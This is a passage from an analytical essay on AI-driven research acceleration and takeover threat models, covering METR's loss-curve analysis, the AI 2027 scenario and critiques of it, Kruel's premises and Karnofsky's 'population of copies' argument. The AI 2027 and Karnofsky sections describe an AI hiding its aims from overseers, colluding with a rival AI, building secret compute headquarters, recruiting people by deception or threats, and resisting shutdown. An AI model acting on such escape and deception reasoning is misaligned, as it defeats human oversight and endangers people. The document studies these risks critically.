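There is a simple explanation for the fall that doesn't involve AI doing research. By Mowshowitz's reading of the data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary human research that had built up over two years, and then used spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw thinks METR was wrong to leave this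 explanation out of its analysis.

The timing supports gw. The loss curve bends in February 2026, and the work behind a model is done months before the model appears. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and before June all the agents together worked fewer hours than the human staff, so AI can hardly have caused the start of the fall. It may have contributed more to the latest models, since Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that researchers' use of agents has recently grown very quickly.

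Other measures of ability show no such break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a note, published on 5 December, in which METR suggests that the gap may exist because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

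Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The index can therefore rise steadily while the source of the gains changes. If reinforcement learning supplied most of OpenAI's gains until 2025 and pretraining supplied more of them in 2026, loss would show a sharp break and the index might show none. The sevenfold figure covers only one stage of training, so it does not mean that AI improved seven times as fast.

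Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on AI development on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The two companies' curves are also hard to compare directly, because differences in training data and in how models divide up text change the numbers.

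### Whether AI caused Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's faster pace has rival explanations too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index also doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Anthropic had no such speed-up that year but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. On this account, Anthropic got the same one-time benefit later.

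Epoch AI supports the first half of this explanation. It found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. One of the four measures it examined, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that setup.

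METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree about why the faster pace has continued. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted, so readers have little public evidence for choosing its explanation over nostalgebraist's.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's public data and found that it fits a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that progress could slow again if the jump came from an unusual amount of computing power, and Mythos reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's previous largest. However, METR, which saw the compute figures, is confident that compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration.

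### What researchers expect

For a study published in 2026, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, before any of the acceleration described here. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use, and METR's assessment did rely partly on models that Anthropic had not released.

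Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, expects "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI speeds up research, but that friction removes part of the gain in each round, so the loop doesn't run away. A related argument is that data will be the bottleneck, because outside code and mathematics people have to collect the evidence an AI learns from. The record of 2026 is consistent with this argument but doesn't confirm it, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which have plentiful data, and nobody has comparable measurements for other tasks.

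Other people now expect powerful AI sooner than they did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he predicted, largely because of AI's results in mathematics, that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

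Erdil's forecast is compatible with METR's finding, because a doubled pace doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. The table uses the growth models' formula, 1/(1 − *s*), to calculate how strong a loop each speed in METR's range would need. At 100%, the loop sustains itself. The calculation again assumes that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, and it attributes all of the acceleration to AI.

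| Overall progress, compared with before | Progress in algorithms | Strength of loop that would eventually produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 80% |

A loop too weak to sustain itself could still reach even the top of METR's range. A self-sustaining loop would also pass through each of these speeds as it accelerated.

### Telling a loop from a one-time gain

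The most useful data would show how the pace of AI progress changes from here. If Anthropic and OpenAI have been working through a backlog or getting a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, progress should fall back towards its old rate. If there is a weak feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, progress should level off at a higher rate. If that loop sustains itself, progress will keep accelerating even if the companies stop adding people and chips.

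It will take time to tell whether progress is steady or explosive. If the efficiency of algorithms now doubles every three months, a steady pace would make it 4 times as high after six months and 16 times as high after a year. In an explosive process where each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, it would be 4.8 times as high after six months and about 100 times as high after a year. METR's estimates are too uncertain to separate 4 from 4.8, but they might separate 16 from 100 if the tests can still measure the models by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

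Even a rising curve would be ambiguous unless the companies also published, for the same dates, how many researchers they employ and how much computing power they use for experiments and for training runs. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rise came from better algorithms or bigger budgets.

A company could also measure AI's contribution directly by having some teams work with last year's models for a few months and comparing their results with those of similar teams using current models. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether AI's help is growing fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Accidental restrictions are a poor substitute for such an experiment. When OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure computing environments in August 2026, the chips allocated to models of that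 class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted most of the lost work to other models. Total computing hardly changed, so we can't infer from the episode how much slower research would be without the best AI.

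## The AI 2027 scenario

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI concern only the first two of the five steps. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an attempt to describe all five in a month-by-month story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, until an AI takes over the world in 2030. In a second ending, which branches off in late 2027, people slow AI development and stay in control. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

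### What a research speed-up means

AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI. It applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. Computing power keeps growing at its usual pace.

In June 2027 of the story, the multiplier is 10. A year at that speed would bring ten ordinary years of progress in algorithms and one in computing power. Since each counts for half, overall progress would be:

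10 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 5.5 ordinary years

The ten years of progress are what people would have achieved in ten years without AI, allowing for any slowdown as ideas run out. If people would have reached a hard limit after five years, OpenBrain reaches it after six months.

### Four milestones in nine months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the rest would take if the computing power used for training did not grow.

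| Milestone | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best coder in AI research, but 30 times as fast and in huge numbers | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: beats the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best beats the company's median one | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
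| Superintelligence: has a similar margin at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones. Between the second and third, for example, it climbs from 25 to 250 and averages about 64, so 19 years of research fit into less than four months.

Altogether, AI does 118 years of human research in about a year. That speed depends heavily on the largest multipliers. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the same research would take about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland are also very uncertain about when superintelligence will arrive. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

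### Where the figures come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder comes from multiplying several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on its best project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and waste less computing power (1.2 to 2 times). They make smaller adjustments for richer experiments and for blind spots that all the copies share. The result is 5.8, which they round down. Multiplying a longer list of similar guesses gives 417 for a superhuman researcher. They reject that figure because it "feels too high", which is sensible, but doing so also casts doubt on the 5, since they calculated it the same way.

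Kokotajlo and Lifland use surveys to estimate the 25. Six AI safety researchers said they would work about 60% as fast with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading companies, whose work needs more chips. From this they infer that researchers who think 30 times as fast with the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. They multiply by 3, a number they got by brainstorming, for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. After a deduction for lack of diversity, the result is 26.

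The other method starts from guesses by five current or former employees of AI companies about how much 30 fast copies of every colleague would speed up AI progress, and it gives a 24-fold speedup. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The friends also estimated that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff were as good at choosing experiments as its best researcher rather than its median one. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that gains in skill far beyond the human range would speed up progress as much as gains within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the gap between good and excellent researchers shows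 no sign of a ceiling, which is a reason to expect some further gain but not a way to estimate its size.

The 19 years come from a short calculation. By the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, people will have done about ten years of research at the 2025 rate. Getting from there to a superhuman researcher takes five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total must grow by that factor twice more:

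15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the earlier gap took ten years instead of five, the answer would be 60. A few outside forecasters the project consulted expected this stage to last a year with AI's help, rather than four months.

The third of the five steps, in which the gains carry over to other abilities, appears in the last stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that extending superhuman ability from AI research to every other mental task takes half as much improvement as the previous stage, because they expect many research skills to transfer. Few writers put a number on this step, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have no data to support theirs.

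Their figures also imply much higher returns to research than Forethought's, with efficiency doubling four times for every doubling of effort instead of 1.2 times. They think Forethought gives too little weight to abilities that older methods could never reach. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. This is a fair objection to measuring efficiency alone, but it doesn't show that the figure should be four.

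### From advice to factories

No simulation covers the second half of the story, which begins in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor to serve its own interests and hides this from its overseers, who rely on weaker AI systems to check its work. By December, cabinet officials and leading members of Congress consult the successor for hours every day. A few months later, they almost always take its advice.

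The AI Futures Project argues that the plot would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe the AI is safe and fear losing to China. This is more believable than Bostrom's social manipulation superpower. But it is a story, supported at most by the tabletop exercises, and it depends on close decisions. If two of the ten committee members had voted differently, the company would have stopped using the AI.

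The AI then gains material power through America's rivalry with China. It warns the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI gives the Chinese military the same warning about America. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and let AI plan new factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories on its instructions. Bostrom left open how an AI in a data centre would get laboratories and equipment, but in AI 2027 people provide them.

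Sceptics hope that rival AI systems will keep each other in check, and DeepCent's AI could have done so by exposing the American one. Instead, the two AIs secretly agree to share the world and persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor. The AI Futures Project says that nobody could build such a successor today, but that it will be easy once somebody has learned to control a superintelligence's goals. AI 2027 offers only narrative in support of this part of the scenario.

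The AI Futures Project compares the switch to robot production with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so the project estimates that converting a tenth of US car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The robots would help to build more factories, and by the end of 2028 in the scenario, the zones are making a million robots a month.

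AI 2027 assumes that this conversion goes about five times as fast as the wartime one, because superintelligences could direct every worker by phone and track every part. It acknowledges that this would be faster than any conversion in history. It also cites a claim that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, though it takes this "with a massive grain of salt". Better coordination would certainly save time lost to mistakes and late deliveries, but it would save much less of the time needed to make machine tools. Assembling a data centre from chips that somebody else has already made is also easier than building an industry.

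The project also estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. It infers from this that a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. But the factory assembles steel, batteries and electronics made elsewhere, so a fair comparison would include the weight of the mines, steelworks and chip plants that supply them. A car is also much simpler to make than a car factory.

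The scenario's numbers are hard to reconcile, even on the project's own assumptions. The project puts the acceleration in economic growth at 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the economy would double roughly every eight months instead of every twenty years. At that rate, production would rise from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to three or four million in early 2030. The world's carmakers already build more machines than that, yet in the scenario the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by then. The scenario therefore requires much faster growth in 2029. The project discusses faster possibilities, such as artificial algae that double twice a day, but only as something that might happen eventually.

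In mid-2030, two and a half years after becoming superintelligent, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. That is more than three times as long as it took to go from superhuman coder to superintelligence. So the fourth step is slow even in this story of a very fast takeoff, and humanity loses mainly because nobody with the power to object does so in time.

### titotal's critique of the timeline

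Most of the published criticism concerns an earlier question, when the superhuman coder will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates this date, and titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through its code. (titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist.)

One version of the model extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The length starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

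4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve for the length of tasks AI can handle becomes vertical after 45 months, whatever length it starts from. If a superhuman coder has to handle tasks that take a person ten working years of 2,000 hours each, the curve reaches that level in 37 months from a starting length of 15 minutes. If the starting length were a billion times shorter, it would still get there in 45 months.

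The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. The same progress would take 51 months if the reduction were 5%, and 73 months if there were none. The original model included no uncertainty range for this parameter, but Lifland later added one.

A defender can reply that nobody would assume 10% for an AI that started so far behind. titotal accepts that a curve may be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later, but asks for evidence that this one fits. The forecasters argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this, because an AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this actually supported slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

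The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. On the shape of the curve, titotal is more convincing, since the forecasters' reasons support some acceleration but not this particular amount. But the critique doesn't show that the takeoff would be slow. *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a starting date, so a mistake about that date doesn't change its estimate of how long the takeoff would last.

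### Whether detail makes the story more likely

titotal suggests that the story spread so widely because it combined compelling fiction with research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Detail makes a story easier to picture and so easier to believe, but every added detail can only make it less probable. An AI takeover that goes through special economic zones and a sham treaty can't be more likely than an AI takeover of any kind.

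Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, where he says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is still valuable, even if it is unlikely. Many of the details are also replaceable. For example, a takeover could still happen if one of the two AI systems defeated the other instead of striking a deal with it. The chance of a takeover is therefore the sum of the chances of many such scenarios, and we can't estimate that sum from one scenario, however well told.

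Detail makes mistakes easier to find. The AI Futures Project says its scenario would lose much of its value if it merely claimed that a clever enough AI would find a way to win, which is roughly where Bostrom's scenario stops. AI 2027 gives dates and numbers of robots, so readers can check whether they are consistent and compare the scenario with what happened in the years that have now passed.

### The predictions and the record

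The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and a later update from the project score the story's early predictions.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
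| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, from mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against top cybercrime groups, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

In February 2026 the project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

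AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind, but this score may understate progress. The AI Futures Project (2026) commented that it had overestimated how much AI helped in early 2025, before METR's study of programmers came out, which made the later improvement look smaller than it was. The scenario has a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies a multiplier of roughly two to three, if its central estimate is right and AI is the main cause. The scenario may therefore be about on schedule for its most important quantity.

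The forecasters' dates have moved back and forth. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for a superhuman coder, but their medians were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the earlier model, largely because AI is assumed to speed up research less before then.

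The 2026 update moved the dates slightly closer again. Its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles a coder's speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 times normal speed in about 21 months, which puts full automation around the middle of 2028. If AI currently makes coders only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching full automation takes 44 months. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of full automation by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

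The update also makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because the forecasting model now accounts for what Ord calls the generation time by including a training run for each new AI model. In February, Kokotajlo expected about a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

Almost all of these predictions concern AI research and the companies doing it. The one political prediction tested so far, that China would consolidate its AI projects, was wrong. The leading companies are also closer together than the scenario assumes. Even a two-month lead would equal about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms at a multiplier of 25. But with several companies so close, the secret bargain at the end of the scenario might require several AI systems to agree instead of two, and any one of them could expose the others.

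## A hundred experts in ancient Rome and millions of AI copies

In AI 2027, people build the factories that give the AI its power. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, had earlier explained why an AI might be stuck without them. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he imagines sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back in time to conquer the Roman Empire. They know vastly more than the Romans, but Kruel thinks they would lose. Even with a machine gun each, they would soon run out of ammunition and have no industry to make more. The experts' knowledge stands for what an AI could work out just by thinking, the guns for its supercomputer, and Rome for the world today.

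Takeover stories often rely on technology that doesn't exist yet. Kruel calls it "magic" and says it "has to be discovered, adapted and manufactured first". The Rome example illustrates manufacturing. To illustrate discovery, he imagines uploading a Babylonian mathematician to a supercomputer. The mathematician would think much faster, but a lot of modern science came from experiments, which wouldn't speed up with him. He also wouldn't know where to look. Benoît Mandelbrot studied fractals without foreseeing that film-makers would use them to draw landscapes. Kruel concludes that discovery takes a society of people following different interests.

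Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reaches a similar view by comparing a Stone Age genius with an average American. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from living among people who cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace infers that an AI somewhat cleverer than one person won't produce better weapons than a whole society can.

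But a real AI would start in the society that built it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* accepts that an AI in the Amazon jungle or in seventeenth-century London could do very little. Today it could rent computers almost anonymously and impersonate people in video calls. So Kruel's comparison is a good objection to scenarios where an AI needs technology far beyond existing industry, such as molecular manufacturing, but a poor one to scenarios where it can win with what factories already make. Kruel also overlooks that the hundred experts could offer their services to a general who wanted to be emperor, as Roman generals often did, instead of fighting the legions.

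### Kruel's five premises

Kruel was arguing against donations to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. He lists five premises that must all be true for an intelligence explosion to happen:

1. Fast and dangerous self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome once somebody creates an AI with general intelligence.
5. People will develop such an AI quickly.

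He illustrates the gap between the second and third premises with antimatter. Half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but producing that much would take two billion years. He calls the case for an intelligence explosion "strongly conjunctive" because it needs every premise, so its probability is the probability that all of them are true together.

The five premises overlap heavily, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. Self-improvement also can't be the default outcome unless it is feasible, so the fourth premise implies the first three, and only the probabilities of the fourth and fifth need to be multiplied.

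| How the premises are related | All five hold, if each alone has an 80% chance | All five hold, if each alone has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 3% |
| The fourth implies the first three; the fifth is independent | 64% | 25% |
| All true or all false together | 80% | 50% |

Someone who gives each of five premises an 80% chance, *given that the earlier premises hold*, should still multiply the five probabilities and get 33%. The mistake is to estimate each premise on its own and then multiply as if the premises were independent.

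The fourth and fifth premises are also stronger than an explosion requires. Self-improvement needn't happen by default if companies pursue it on purpose, as OpenAI does. And people could take decades to build an AI that then improves itself in months. Kruel supports the fifth premise by arguing that slow development would let people learn from small mistakes, but that affects how dangerous an explosion would be, not whether one happens.

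Two other claims, which Kruel places under the first and third premises, matter more: that running a clever program is enough to overpower humanity, and that an AI could acquire the resources it needs. Neither follows from anything else on his list, and an argument for takeover has to support both.

### Multiplying stages and counting routes

Yudkowsky distrusts forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

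Yudkowsky objects to the 25%, though he doesn't call the August forecast of 2% foolish, since unlikely things do happen. If Trump has already won four stages, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, so Silver should have given him higher chances in the later stages from the start. Even people who know this rule find it hard to imagine being surprised and then change their estimates as much as a real surprise would make them.

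He identifies two more errors. People forget that there may be other routes to the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. People also avoid assigning high probabilities. A process with ten stages, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeds 60% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will estimate 11%. A sceptic can make the estimate as low as he likes by adding stages.

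Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's many-stage estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answered that his figures did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases before anybody called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, added that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

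Kaufman is right that the method is sound. The probability of a chain of steps is the product of the probabilities of each step, provided that every step is necessary and each probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. For the five steps from a modest AI to overwhelming power, this means judging the fourth step on the assumption that AI already surpasses people at strategy and engineering, and that companies have probably spent years building robots for it to control. Judging it by what AI can do today gives too low a probability.

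Believers in takeover make the opposite calculation. They say that an AI could win by any of several routes, so that stopping one achieves little. If there are three independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

Dependence between the routes lowers the chance that at least one works here. Suppose all three require the AI to hide its aims from its developers first, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, and each route then works one time in three. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 21%. If the routes succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. The calculation also goes wrong if the "routes" are only first steps, as hacking, persuasion and making money may be, since none of them is a way to defeat an army.

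### Karnofsky's population of copies

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky made an argument that avoids most of Kruel's list, because it needs neither an intelligence explosion nor new physics. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He argues that there could soon be so many copies that they would rival humanity in numbers and resources. He returned to the idea in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview whose full title adds "even if they're no smarter than humans".

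The numbers come from the difference between training an AI and running it. Using figures adapted from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 arithmetical operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power that trained it could then run copies for:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. This is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. One reader asked how a company that had spent its whole budget on training would pay for this. Karnofsky replied that a company able to raise the money for a speculative project could raise at least as much again once the project had worked.

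Karnofsky's assumption that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second looks reasonable. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each piece of text it writes. At Nintil's figure of roughly 60 pieces a second, one copy needs about 2 × 10^13 operations a second. A large modern model could well need 10^14.

The training figure is much further from anything that exists. The largest training runs of 2025 with public estimates used around 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That is only enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. Counting chips gives a higher number of copies. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps a third of that in practice, so it could run three copies. A company with a million such chips, a scale the largest companies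 have reached or passed, could run three million. It would need a hundred times as much computing power to run 300 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's supply of computing power doubles every seven months. If the company's supply grew at the same rate, it would reach that level in just under four years.

So if an AI of this kind arrived soon, it would start with millions of copies instead of hundreds of millions. But copies don't sleep, so three million of them could work as many hours as about 13 million full-time employees. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more copies.

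These copies largely answer Grace's objection about the Manhattan Project. She says an AI won't match a society's achievements unless it is as large as a society, but she accepts that many AI systems together might make great progress. However, the number of copies only matters if they can do whole jobs, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents still often needed a person's help with longer tasks.

### From wages to weapons

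Karnofsky expects the copies to earn as much as well-paid scientists, programmers and traders. If three million copies did the work of 13 million full-time workers, at $100,000 per worker, they would bring in about $1.3 trillion a year, more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States spent on its military in 2024. But that many new workers would push down pay for these jobs, and a million equally good traders would mostly take money from one another.

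The larger problem is that the AI doesn't own what it earns. Grace expects the money to go to the companies that own the copies, because an AI doesn't need wages to keep working. It may also have no legal right to hold property or make contracts. An AI that wants its own resources therefore has to steal them or find people who will hold them for it. Even 1% of the income would be $13 billion a year, and a company is likely to notice that much missing.

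Karnofsky's answer is that the AI could set up a "headquarters", where its copies can run without the risk of somebody switching them off. It could recruit people by deceiving them, threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them well once it is in charge. These people would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. The copies could also find security holes in their own company's computers and appear to be doing their assigned work. If AI already flew many of a country's drones, the copies might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

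Electricity limits how large a secret headquarters could be. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Ten thousand copies would need some 3,300 chips and 5 megawatts, which is a small data centre that would attract no attention. A million copies would need about 470 megawatts, half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Karnofsky's full 300 million would need about 140 gigawatts, over a quarter of the electricity that the United States uses on average. Newer chips can run several times as many copies on the same power, but most of the copies would still have to run in data centres that everybody knows about, so the AI would have to hide what they were doing there.

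Kruel thought this impossible. He argued that an AI gains nothing by lying if its makers can inspect its algorithms, and that if it can predict how its improved versions will behave, its makers could use the same methods on it. This would be a good argument if people had written the AI line by line, but developers train modern models and can't reliably read a model's aims from its billions of parameters. The model may be no better at this than they are. It would then take a risk whenever it built a successor, but people have taken the same risk with every model so far.

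Kruel's argument that money is hard to use is stronger. An AI couldn't build a new Intel or Apple in a few years without anybody noticing, since running a company takes time and a lot of practical knowledge. This is also the least developed part of Karnofsky's argument. He lists ways for the headquarters to become strong enough to attack: making large amounts of military equipment, taking over other people's computers and weapons, or developing something like a biological weapon. He doesn't estimate how long any of them would take.

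These options also differ in how much the AI depends on people. To match an army with its own equipment, it needs mines, steelworks and factories, so it faces the same delays as the robot economy in AI 2027. A biological weapon needs far less, but it would kill the people who run the power stations and replace broken chips. Unless the AI had robots to do that work, it would soon stop running. It might do better to keep the weapon as a threat. Karnofsky suggests that people would hesitate to attack a well-armed headquarters, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

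People would also depend on the AI. If copies did a large part of the world's work, switching them all off to stop the plot would also stop hospitals and food deliveries. Karnofsky adds that a country that switched them off would lose the use of its own servers and robots, while the headquarters kept working.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky openly assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, because he only wants to show that they could win if they tried. His numbers are frightening because of that cooperation. If three million copies each followed their separate instructions instead, most of them would be working for people who want to stop the plot.

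Whether the copies could keep a plan secret depends heavily on how alike they are. If a million independent conspirators each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, it would stay secret only 37% of the time. Copies of one model aren't independent, since they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one keeps the secret, most of the others probably will too. But a company that catches one copy plotting also learns something about the others, and it can test them with the same bait.

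Different models are harder to unite. If five companies each run two leading models, all the copies in the world share only ten sets of parameters, but the ten models may have different goals. Karnofsky thought it at least reasonably likely that they would have many goals in common, because companies develop them by similar methods. One reader objected that if AI systems pursue their goals to extremes, even a small difference between two systems' goals could ruin their cooperation. For example, two AIs that each want to control everything can't both succeed.

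Some critics think this rivalry would give people a warning. An AI might rebel too early and fail because waiting until it was strong enough to win would risk a stronger AI with other goals arriving first. People would then tighten security and watch the remaining systems more closely. This is plausible, though a warning helps only if people act on it before the next, more capable AI tries. The argument also requires an AI reckless enough to gamble on a small chance of success, and a more patient one might offer to work for the stronger AI instead.

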